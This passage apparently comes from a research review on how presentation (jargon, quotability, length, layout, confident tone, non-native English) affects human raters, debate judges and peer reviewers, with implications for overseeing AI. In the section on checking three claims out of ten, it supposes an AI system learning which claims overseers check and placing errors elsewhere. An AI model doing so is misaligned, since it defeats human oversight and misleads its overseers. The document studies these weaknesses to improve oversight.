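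Evidence is mixed on whether motivation reduces the illusory truth effect. Stump, Rummel and Voss cite earlier work in which repetition had less influence on people who were motivated and had attention to spare. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, however, a cue meant to motivate participants made no difference, and Ye and colleagues note that the effect persists when researchers reward accuracy. Paying overseers to be accurate is therefore unlikely to prevent the effect on its own.

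### Why jargon can help a weak argument

Jargon makes text harder to read, but it doesn't always count against an argument. In an experiment with 650 people, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* found that jargon disrupted fluent reading even when the text defined the terms. Bullock (2019) argues that this feeling of difficulty does harm beyond any failure to understand the text. But other researchers have found that explanations with jargon are more satisfying.

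Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, worked out how both findings can be true. Across nine experiments with 6,698 participants, they varied how complete an explanation was and whether it contained jargon. One explanation of why some candy gives off sparks when crushed was circular: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added jargon about charged leptons and electromagnetic waves without filling in the missing steps.

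Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points. It did not detectably change satisfaction with complete explanations, which set out each step from cause to effect, but it lowered their comprehensibility by 0.55 points. People found complete explanations less satisfying and less comprehensible when jargon replaced plain words.

Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. Consistent with this, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers weren't relying on knowledge of the terms. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations too, and it didn't make those more satisfying.

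Jargon can therefore make an argument seem more credible even while making it harder to read. A lay judge can see that "Ridership rose because people respond to lower fares" explains very little. "Ridership rose through the own-price elasticity of transit demand" explains no more, but the judge may assume that the technical term stands for a mechanism. A critic who has already explained why January and July aren't comparable has no such gap to hide and would mostly lose readers by using technical terms, so jargon can favour the side with the weaker argument.

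Asking people for details reduced the illusion. They were less satisfied with the circular, jargon-filled explanations after trying to answer a follow-up question about them, and also after trying to write an explanation of their own.

Results are more mixed outside these artificial explanations. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) found that jargon didn't lower a scientist's credibility or perceived expertise, but avoiding it made the scientist seem more honest and well-meaning. Fluency still helped to explain how credible readers found the source.

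### From trivia to long arguments

Much of this research uses single statements, chosen so that participants are unlikely to know whether they are true. Overseers are in a similar position when they meet a claim they can't check. With a long argument, though, they can also consider the evidence it cites, whether its steps follow and what an opponent says in reply. Ease probably has less effect when there is more to weigh, although Silva and colleagues' star ratings show that better information doesn't eliminate the effect.

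Oppenheimer's application essays, at 138 to 253 words, are closer in length to a real argument, but his students judged the writer or the application rather than whether particular claims were true. Lux and Schnepf tested complex wording in science messages and found that it did harm only among readers strongly inclined to believe in conspiracies. This is a reason to doubt that dense prose makes every argument less credible to every reader.

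Ease of reading may sway raters and debate judges more than reviewers, because raters and judges see easy and difficult arguments together and a reviewer often doesn't. Stump, Rummel and Voss describe an experiment in which ease affected truth judgements only when people saw easy and difficult statements mixed together. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that showed each person both repeated and new statements and studies that gave them to separate groups, but only five of their 366 effect sizes came from the second kind. Oppenheimer's students saw one version each, and most of his results still favoured the easier text.

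Expertise should help when overseers can apply it, since people seem to rely on knowledge more than fluency when the two conflict. But Oppenheimer suggests that experts, who read their own field's jargon fluently, might take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. Presentation would then affect expert and lay overseers differently, and averaging their results together could hide both effects.

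Even a weak effect could matter in training. An effect of 0.17, the figure for repeated headlines, would make raters prefer the easier of two equally good answers about 55 percent of the time, the same preference as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example. Experiments on overseers of AI are needed to find out whether readability affects them that much.

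## Which claims get quoted, checked and answered

Experiments on ease of reading mostly measure how true people think a statement is. An overseer reading a long argument also has to choose which statements to check, and presentation could affect that choice even if it didn't affect how true the statements seemed. For example, two judges might both accept a report on a fare cut, one after checking the passenger counts and the other after checking a remark about the weather, but only the first would have been likely to find a mistake in the counts.

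### Checking three claims out of ten

Suppose a report makes ten claims, one of them false, and an overseer has time to check three. If the overseer picks three at random, the chance of checking the false claim is 30 percent. If the overseer instead picks three at random from the five most quotable claims, the chance is 60 percent if the false claim is among those five and zero if it isn't.

Whether this is better than checking at random depends on q, the probability that the false claim is among the five quotable ones. The overseer finds the false claim with probability 0.6q, which is above 30 percent only when q is more than one half. q could easily be that high if the quotable claims are slogans. "Cheap fares fill buses", for example, is quotable partly because it leaves out the exceptions, which can also make it false. But the false claim could also be one that few readers would think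 of quoting, such as "The same automatic counters remained in use from January to July". An AI system that learned which claims overseers check could keep its errors out of them, and q would fall towards zero. It couldn't exploit random checking like this, because every claim would have the same 30 percent chance of being checked.

Extra overseers help only if they don't all miss the same thing. If one of an argument's ten claims is false and three overseers each check three claims at random, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one of them checks the false claim. But if all three consider only the same five quotable claims and the false one isn't among them, they will all miss it.

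The example is exaggerated, since nobody picks claims by quotability alone. Most of the evidence on how much wording affects which claims people pick comes from films, politics, an online forum and the courts.

### What makes a line quotable

In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) took about 2,200 film lines that users of the Internet Movie Database had listed as memorable. They paired each one with an unlisted line of the same length, spoken by the same character as close by in the script as possible.

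In about 60 percent of the pairs, the memorable line had the less common words, measured against newspaper text. Its sentence pattern was no more unusual than the other line's, and was more ordinary by one measure. The memorable lines also fitted other contexts better. They used "a" and "an" more, and had fewer third-person pronouns and past-tense verbs, which tend to refer to particular people, things or events. "Cheap fares fill buses" is general in this way, while "They don't, for the reason I gave about July" has a third-person pronoun and a past-tense verb.

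The researchers then trained a program to pick the memorable line in each pair using 52 measures of wording. It was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Six people averaged 78 percent on pairs from films they hadn't seen, though each judged only 11 or 12 pairs. About 11,300 people who later took an online version averaged 72 percent.

Wording therefore predicts which lines people single out, but the two lines in a pair also differ in meaning. An unusual word may reflect an unusual idea, so the result doesn't show that rewording a line would make it memorable. The memorable lines also had longer words on average, which readability formulas count as harder, so a line can evidently be quotable without being especially readable.

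In *You are no Jack Kennedy*, Tan, Peng and Smith (2018) used a similar design for US presidential campaign debates from 1980 to 2016. From each debate, they took the 10 percent of sentences that newspapers quoted most and paired each with a less quoted sentence of similar length by the same speaker, no more than three turns away. On about 14,000 pairs, their program picked the more quoted sentence 66 percent of the time. The 200 people they recruited online were right 60 percent of the time.

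The quoted sentences had more negative words and more contrasts using words like "not" and "but", and they used "I" more and "we" less. Like the film lines, they used "a" and "an" more. But their words were common in newspapers, unlike those in the film lines, so rare words don't always make a sentence more quotable.

It is hard to tell whether a sentence gets quoted for its wording or its content. In one pair of Bernie Sanders's sentences from 2016, newspapers quoted his attack on the "casino capitalist process" 23 times and never quoted his line about helping small and medium-sized businesses. Three out of five people guessed wrong about which one was quoted. Tan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the newspapers' choice, including the catchy phrase, the sentence's parallel structure and Hillary Clinton's partial agreement in reply. They also found that quoted sentences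 shared more words with what other speakers said nearby. Newspapers may partly have been quoting whatever the candidates were arguing about.

The choice of quotations can affect the verdict of people who see little else of the source, such as judges in AI debates who see only the quoted passages. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which people who had only read coverage of a 2004 presidential debate rated John Kerry more negatively than people who had watched it. The coverage had highlighted his remark about Dick Cheney's daughter, which made little impression on the live audience.

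### Which sentences opponents answer

Opponents, by contrast, usually quote a sentence to attack it. Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a symbol to replies that succeed. The researchers counted a sentence as attacked if a reply quoted it, and as successfully attacked if that exchange earned the symbol. Almost all the quotations were attacks. In a sample of 500 replies, challengers simply agreed with 0.4 percent of the sentences they quoted.

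The table gives odds ratios for some kinds of sentence. A ratio of 2 in the first column would mean that the odds of attack were twice as high as for other sentences. The second column compares attacks that changed the poster's mind with attacks that didn't.

| Kind of sentence | Odds ratio for being attacked | Odds ratio for the attack succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| "Why" or "how" question | 1.77 | 1.27 |
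| Negative in sentiment | 1.34 | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Hypothetical | 1.29 | 1.07 (not significant) |
| Definition | 1.04 (not significant) | 1.32 |
| Personal story | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Cites a source | 0.53 | 1.17 |

Challengers often attacked negative remarks, but those attacks were no more successful than others. They tended to avoid sentences that cited a source, although attacks on these succeeded more often. Jo and colleagues suggest that people change their minds when someone undermines a fact they thought they had evidence for. It may also be that only well-informed challengers attack cited claims, and the study can't rule out differences in skill.

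Content seems to have mattered more than tone in determining which sentences were attacked. A program that picked the sentence in each post most likely to be attacked was right 47.1 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for a random pick. Removing its measures of tone made almost no difference (47.0 percent), while removing its measures of content lowered accuracy to 45.2 percent. The researchers also read 156 attacks to see what the challengers objected to. The most common objections were that the sentence was true but didn't support the main claim (19 percent) and that it overlooked cases pointing the other way (18 percent).

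People can also do better than random checking. When students picked one sentence to attack in each post, 27.8 percent of their picks were sentences that had been successfully attacked, compared with 18.9 percent for random picks.

Jo and colleagues didn't measure readability or grammar, so their results don't show how challengers treat awkward sentences. Their program could also have missed some answers to such sentences, because a challenger who restated one in plain words before refuting it might not have reused enough of the original to be counted as quoting it.

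Professional fact-checkers also seem to choose claims mainly by content. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) says they concentrate on claims that look doubtful, and FactCheck.org says it picks statements on topics in the news. But fact-checkers often disagree about which claims to check. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) compared nine organizations' coverage of the same four debates from 2016. Of 5,415 sentences, at least one organization selected 880, at least two selected 388, and all nine selected only one. This disagreement helps with finding errors, because the nine organizations would have covered far fewer sentences if they had all chosen the same claims.

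### What judges copy from briefs

US Supreme Court opinions often reuse wording from briefs, the written arguments submitted to the justices. Researchers measure this with plagiarism-detection software, which finds phrases of six or more words that a brief and an opinion share. In *Counting on Quality*, Feldman (2016) applied it to 9,498 briefs by the parties to cases between 1946 and 2013. He scored the writing on passive verbs, wordiness, lively language, sentence length and positive tone. On average, opinions shared 10.3 percent of their wording with the 100 best-written briefs and 5.7 percent with the 100 worst.

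Those are the extremes. Writing quality explains little of the variation in shared wording between ordinary briefs. In a random sample of 1,000, Feldman's score accounted for about 2.4 percent of that variation, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade for 0.3 percent.

Collins, Corley and Hamner (2015), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, studied 2,016 briefs from outsiders with an interest in a case. They estimated that opinions took 13 percent more wording from a brief that was one standard deviation clearer, and 6 percent more from one whose sentences were one standard deviation shorter. Because opinions take so little from any one of these briefs, the 13 percent comes to about 25 words in an opinion of average length. The author's identity mattered much more, with opinions taking 135 percent more wording from briefs by the Solicitor General, who represents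 the federal government.

Both studies control for several other influences, such as the justices' ideology, but neither compares clearer and less clear versions of the same argument. Lawyers who write clearly may also reason better, and the measure of clarity depends partly on counts of words about causes and certainty, which are part of an argument's substance. Shared wording can also come from a standard legal phrase or an earlier court's opinion. The evidence supports a small association between clear writing and reuse, but it is weaker evidence that clear writing causes reuse.

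Writing that gets an argument copied doesn't always help it win. *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing*, a review by Hazelton and Hinkle, draws on their own analysis of more than 26,000 briefs. More readable briefs made the Court's opinion more similar to their arguments but had no significant effect on which side won. Feldman, however, found that the chance of winning was about 20 percent higher at the top of his quality scale than at the bottom. Hazelton and Hinkle call the overall evidence on good writing mixed. A study that recorded only who won could easily have missed the effect on what the justices wrote.

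### Credit and scrutiny

Being quoted is good for an argument in some settings and bad in others. Collins and colleagues examined 1,032 phrases that appeared in both opinions and a sample of outsiders' briefs, and the justices were criticizing the argument in only seven of them. On ChangeMyView, people nearly always quoted an argument to attack it. The difference comes largely from the reader's role. A justice can ignore an outsider's weak argument, but is expected to answer the parties' arguments and often criticizes them.

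In an AI debate, the judge may remember a quotable claim such as "Cheap fares fill buses" and repeat it in the verdict, but the claim also gives the opponent a short, definite statement to refute. In an interview that Feldman quotes, Justice Stephen Breyer warned lawyers, "If you're very clear, you might just be very clearly wrong." A slogan therefore helps a debater most when the opponent can't answer it or there is no opponent.

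Awkward wording can keep readers from noticing a strong claim. Chief Justice John Roberts said bad writing can lose a strong case because "we may not see that you've got a strong case". Justice Samuel Alito recalled reading a brief twice without understanding its point. Readers could miss the clumsily worded bus objection in the same way.

Unclear wording can also protect a weak claim. If the report's sentence about the automatic counters is long and muddled, an overseer might skip it and accept the conclusion that depends on it. This works only if the overseer accepts unclear claims. In *Zablocki v. Redhail*, a case about a Wisconsin law that restricted marriage for parents who owed child support, the Supreme Court noted that the state's brief had not made clear how the law protected children. According to Feldman, the Court therefore gave the state's position no credence. An overseer who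 treats unclear claims as unproven removes the advantage of obscuring weak ones, but will also reject some strong claims that are badly written.

### What overseers of AI read and check

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's gaze and mouse movements as they read AI answers and found that they paid more attention to the early part, especially when the answer was long. A false claim near the end of a long report may therefore get less attention however it is worded. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people and found that they read the answers they preferred differently from the ones they rejected. That doesn't show whether the reading pattern led to the preference or followed from it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to record which words raters skip and reread, a method that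 is practical with many more people than eye-tracking is.

People can look at a claim without checking it, and the evidence on checking is partly self-reported. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, 51 percent said they do so selectively and 11 percent said they never do. One participant reported checking only answers that seemed "wrong or unclear". Such a person would check awkwardly worded answers and be more likely to miss false ones that read smoothly.

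Other experiments varied the help people received. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Explanations written by a language model made them faster, but made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the document were a better compromise between speed and accuracy. The explanations and passages differed in content as well as style, so the result can't be attributed to readability. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people researched a model's claims online, and one group received the model's guidance on how to evaluate them.

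None of these experiments compared how often overseers check the same claim in crisp and clumsy versions. Liu and colleagues varied the rhetoric in AI debates, but they measured the judge's verdict. An experiment on checking could give overseers the ten-claim report with the false claim worded either way, let them look up any three claims, and record which ones they chose. It would need conditions with and without an opponent, because an opponent who points out the false claim could make its wording matter much less.

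## What raters reward in model answers

Researchers know much more about which AI answers people prefer than about which claims they check. Most studies have found that raters prefer longer answers and care less about plain wording than about length, layout or a confident tone.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked two groups of crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models that are now several generations old. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The other marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained, such as repetition, refusing a reasonable request or getting a fact wrong. Refusals lowered the overall scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

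General impressions also influenced the people who marked errors. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, these raters correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer false.

The researchers then tested whether style could hide errors. They gave the models hidden instructions to be cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

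| Hidden instruction | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found an error rate in assertive answers 11 times as high as the rate raters reported. For cautious answers, it was less than twice as high. The researchers' percentages are rough, because they checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what the experiment was testing. Still, raters reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, and nothing suggests that the assertive answers were more accurate. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from length, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

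Raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They received 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median rater earned just over £13 an hour, so spent less than three minutes on each pair. Few people could check every fact in two answers in that time.

Complexity had less influence on how raters spotted errors. Their estimates of factual errors did not vary significantly with the complexity of the answers, even though the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones.

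Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, both judged by a third group of raters, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures don't show that style raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assured. A link between assertiveness and quality is also unsurprising because the question about assertiveness also asked how persuasive the answer was. Raters tended to see simple answers as less assertive, so some of the apparent benefit of complexity may come from confidence.

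The correlation with complexity seems to conflict with Oppenheimer's experiments, in which long words made authors seem less intelligent, but the two studies varied complexity in different ways. Oppenheimer swapped words in existing texts, whereas Hosking and colleagues told the models to write "as if you were talking to a child" or as an expert would. An adult who asks for a news summary could reasonably dislike one written for a child.

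Confidence is also harder to separate from substance than vocabulary is. "The fare cut may have raised ridership" claims less than "The fare cut raised ridership", and it is more accurate because the passenger counts come from different seasons, January and July. A rater who prefers the second sentence is rewarding both a confident tone and a claim that goes beyond the evidence.

These experiments show almost nothing about how raters treat awkward prose, because models rarely write it. In the first experiment, raters found grammar or spelling mistakes in only 0.8 to 1.4 percent of answers, depending on the model. Researchers who want to study the effect of clumsy writing have to create clumsy answers, since ordinary rating data contain so few.

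### Wrong answers against short or ungrammatical ones

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in 12 different ways. Some answers were correct and well written. Others contained factual errors, or read as if someone still learning English had written them. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Another, written in a learner's English, began, "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation".

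A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, did the same. Their qualification was a master's degree from an English-speaking country, however, and the questions needed no specialist knowledge. The table gives the results as Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means an answer should win about 64 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

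| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers, 100 words | Crowdworkers, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
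| Correct, in a learner's grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowdworkers rated 100-word answers with several major factual errors slightly above correct answers with a language learner's grammar mistakes. They also rated them 55 points above correct answers of 50 words. Wu and Aji conclude that raters treat factual errors more leniently than brevity or bad grammar. The experts' ratings support only part of this. Experts rated the correct answers with grammar mistakes 216 points above the answers with major errors, enough to win 78 percent of comparisons. But they also rated a 100-word answer with one minor factual error well above a correct answer half as long.

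Both groups penalized brevity more than bad grammar. Halving a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points with crowdworkers and 133 with experts, while a learner's grammar lowered the longer answer's score by 76 and 54. The experts' figures rest on only about 33 comparisons for each kind of answer, so their smaller differences could be due to chance.

Crowdworkers may hardly have noticed the bad grammar. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge each answer's language separately, the correct answers led those written in a learner's grammar by only 45 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 56 percent of comparisons.

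This is the closest any of these rater studies comes to testing the clumsy bus objection, but the learner's answers were much easier to understand. They were lists of tips, and a reader can follow "eat healthy foods also" without effort. A reader of the clumsy objection has to keep track of two months, a season and a conclusion through a 54-word sentence. Bad grammar probably hurts an argument more than it hurt these answers.

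### What people vote for

Newer evidence comes mostly from arenas, websites where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 115,000 English-language votes cast on the site Arena in 2024 and 2025. They used a language model to score every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much each property of an answer affected the vote, holding the others constant.

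Accuracy mattered most to raters, particularly at the low end of the scale. An answer that scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy beat one that scored 3 in 73 percent of cases, but a 10 beat a 7 in only 57 percent. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one won 60 percent of the time, so that much extra length helped slightly more than the last three points of accuracy.

Plain wording helped much less. The estimates imply that an answer at the 90th percentile of readability would beat one at the 10th only about 52 percent of the time. Tentative language lowered an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 47.5 percent. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9 percent of users preferred shorter answers.

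French voters showed a similar pattern. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 127,092 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, using 13 measures of presentation. Readability scores barely helped predict which answer won. The odds of winning were 8.3 percent higher for an answer one standard deviation longer, 11 percent higher for one with that much more bold text, and 16.8 percent higher for one with that much more varied vocabulary. Each difference corresponds to a 52 to 54 percent chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that varied vocabulary may partly reflect specific, technical content.

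Length was a bigger advantage among short answers than among long ones. Among answers shorter than the median, a one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with 44.6 percent higher odds of winning. Among longer answers, the odds were 6.3 percent higher.

Simple counts can exaggerate the effect of length. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72 percent of 999 votes, but the ten models differed in ability as well as in length, and those that wrote more tended to be rated higher. Once the analysis accounted for which model wrote each answer, lists and bold text predicted votes better than length did. Fradkin and colleagues and Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for differences between models. Even so, arenas don't randomly assign presentation, so a longer answer may win because it is better in some unmeasured way.

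### Do experts see past length?

Length seems to affect lawyers' choices too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do 30 legal tasks at three levels of depth, precision, reasoning and similar qualities (excellent, good and intermediate). Practising lawyers then compared the results in pairs and chose the version meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time. The version meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs.

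To see how much length had helped, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answer in 300 of the lawyers' pairs, making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged these pairs again. The share of lawyers' choices that went to the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

A simple model splits the result into a part L that depends on which answer is longer and a part Q that depends on everything else:

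before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent answers' original lead. Yang and colleagues don't call the whole length effect bias, because the rewritten answers may have contained more useful analysis. The estimates also depend on the assumption that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

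Doctors' votes seem to be linked more to layout than to length. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians asked models their own medical questions and cast 1,571 votes. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. But length had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for bold text, lists and other features, while bold text and lists still predicted votes. Clinicians gave reasons for only 153 votes, citing depth and detail in about a third of them and accuracy in about a fifth, and people may not know what swayed them.

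How closely a rater's expertise fits the question also matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers judging answers close to their field deferred to the model significantly more often than researchers judging answers squarely within it. A developer who hires experts in medicine or law may mostly get raters whose own field is only close to the question.

### Why longer answers win

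Raters may reward longer answers because they contain more of what people want, but the extra length also brings padding. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorted the contents of 500 model answers into categories. Additional information made up about 21 percent and explanations 11.5 percent, but about 18 percent was irrelevant and another 5 percent was conversational filler.

In the French votes, length helped most when an answer was too short to cover the question, as we would expect if raters value the useful part. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

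The lawyers' choices fit this explanation less well. In the original comparisons, they picked the answer that was both better and longer 64.0 percent of the time when it was up to 337 words longer, and 65.7 percent of the time when it was at least 962 words longer. If they were rewarding extra analysis, the larger difference in length should have swayed them more. They may instead have taken greater length as a sign of more thorough work, however much longer the answer was.

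In the original comparisons, a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have been right 99.3 percent of the time. The actual lawyers did much worse than this, so they weren't judging by length alone. In the rewritten pairs, choosing the longer answer was always wrong.

Skimming could explain why lawyers would rely on such a sign. Half of their comparisons took less than two minutes, and in half of the pairs one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through fewer than 500 in that time. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers had sometimes read one already, but they are unlikely to have read everything closely.

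A person skimming an answer can see at once that it is long and neatly laid out, but finding a mistake in it takes closer reading. The French data offer some support for this. Bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8 percent when people voted after a single exchange with the models, but by only 3.1 percent when they voted after several. The advantage of a varied vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading, hardly changed. However, people chose whether to continue a conversation, and those who did may have cared less about layout from the start.

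All three explanations are probably partly true. An experiment could separate them by adding 200 words of padding to some answers and 200 words of evidence to others, then varying how much time raters had to read. If padding raised scores only among hurried raters, skimming would be the main cause.

### Long answers and concise arguments

Raters can prefer both long answers and concise writing, because a long answer can consist of short sentences. The French voters favoured longer answers but slightly disfavoured those with a larger share of long sentences.

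People also want different lengths for different purposes. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), members of the public who judged survey questions said they preferred simple, direct wording to a lot of detail. A survey question serves one purpose, but someone who asks how to deal with stress may want ten suggestions.

Clarity seems to matter when people compare texts with similar content. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, most strongly for clarity and excitement, but preferred the originals in a substantial share of cases. In Smith, Chilton and Bragg's *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants compared GPT-4o's comments on prejudiced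 wording with comments by trained members of the disability community. They agreed with both equally but significantly preferred the model's, partly for their accessible style.

The weak effect of readability in arenas is poor evidence that raters don't care about clarity, because readability formulas measure clarity badly and nearly all arena answers are clear enough to follow. When neither answer is confusing, raters have to choose on some other basis, such as how much each answer covers.

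It is also unclear how far raters' preference for long answers extends to arguments. A longer answer can include useful suggestions that a shorter one leaves out, but the clear bus objection is complete in one sentence. Raters who reward detail and layout might still choose a reply that listed five benefits of cheap fares in bold and never mentioned the summer, especially if they were skimming.

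## How reviewers and graders treat awkward and non-native English

Awkward prose is rare in AI models' answers but common in the student work and research papers that teachers and peer reviewers judge. Peer review also resembles some kinds of AI oversight more closely than voting on chatbot answers does, since reviewers often have to judge a technical argument quickly and without repeating the research.

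### The same abstract in two kinds of English

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested whether scholars rate the same research lower when its English is non-standard but still understandable. They took four real abstracts about speech and language and edited each into standard academic English. To make the non-standard versions, one Chinese speaker translated the abstracts into Chinese, another translated them back, and the researchers corrected any changes to the science. One of these versions includes the phrase "there is little study of development of the tone in bilingual child", which is odd but easy to follow.

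Scholars rated each abstract's scientific quality on a five-point scale and gave the non-standard versions lower ratings (b = −1.34, p = 0.048). Politzer-Ahles and colleagues don't report an interval, but their test statistic implies a 95 percent interval from about −2.67 to −0.01. If their model takes the usual form, a non-standard abstract had about a quarter of a standard abstract's odds of scoring above any given point on the scale, though the true figure could plausibly be from 7 to 99 percent.

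The researchers call the result statistically inconclusive. Of the 102 people who responded, six got a faulty survey that displayed no abstracts and another 43 rated none, which left 53. Because of another mistake in the survey, half the participants saw all four abstracts in standard English, so only two abstracts appeared in both versions. Comparing the two versions of those abstracts gives a smaller effect, −0.72, with an interval from about −1.84 to 0.40. Only one of the two did clearly better in standard English.

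Later writers have cited the study by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues more confidently than its results allow. González-Dambrauskas, Salluh and colleagues (2024), in *Science over language*, cite it as evidence that reviewers often rate research lower when its English falls short. Reguera (2025), in *Linguistic bias and the hidden costs of science lost in translation*, writes that slight deviations from standard English made reviewers see the authors as non-native speakers and rate their work lower. But Politzer-Ahles and colleagues didn't report what reviewers thought about the authors' first language. They also deliberately made the English worse than that of most non-native scholars they had worked with or read, so the deviations weren't slight.

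### Economics papers before and after editing

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, ran a more informative experiment. They collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, one on its structure and the other on its sentences, and the student then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five different edited ones. They weren't told about the editing, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

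The table shows how editing changed the economists' judgements. The intervals come from the standard errors that Feld and colleagues report.

| Economists' judgement | Effect of editing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | +0.20 standard deviations | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference | +8.4 percentage points | 3.2 to 13.7 |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it | +4.1 percentage points | 0.2 to 7.9 |
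| Chance of rejecting it without sending it to reviewers | −5.1 percentage points | −11.7 to 1.5 |
| Quality of the writing | +0.20 standard deviations | −0.01 to 0.40 |

An effect of 0.20 standard deviations means that an edited paper would outscore an original about 56 percent of the time. The original papers had an average 59 percent chance of acceptance at a conference, so an extra eight points from editing could matter to a student. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a study of one economics journal in which having once been an editor's colleague raised an author's chance of having a paper sent to reviewers by 3.7 points.

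The economists may not have realized how much the writing influenced them, and some may have mistaken better writing for better economics. Eighteen writing experts rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations better written. The economists' ratings of the writing rose by only a third as much, but their ratings of the research rose too.

Editing raised the quality ratings of the worse-written half of the papers by 0.29 standard deviations and those of the better-written half by 0.12. But a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), so the experiment doesn't establish that economists penalize bad writing more than they reward good writing.

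A hurried reader may also have learned more from the edited papers. The editors' guidelines included ensuring that every abstract stated the research question, method and main findings. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, so they might have noticed some findings only because the editors had moved them into the abstract. The guidelines also included removing unnecessary hedging, which can make a claim stronger. Two of the three researchers worked for the editing firm, although the team registered the experiment in advance.

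A 1980 experiment by J. Scott Armstrong had the opposite result. He varied how well the conclusions of four management papers were written, and his results suggested that experts thought less of the better-written versions. Feld and colleagues trust their own result more because they used 30 papers, professional editors and whole papers instead of single sections. They add that attitudes to plain language have changed since 1980. The results may also differ because Armstrong's readers saw only the conclusions, which leave out most of the evidence. Difficult prose may have led them to assume that the papers had more substance than they could see, much as jargon did for the readers of circular explanations in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments.

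### Spelling mistakes and marks for content

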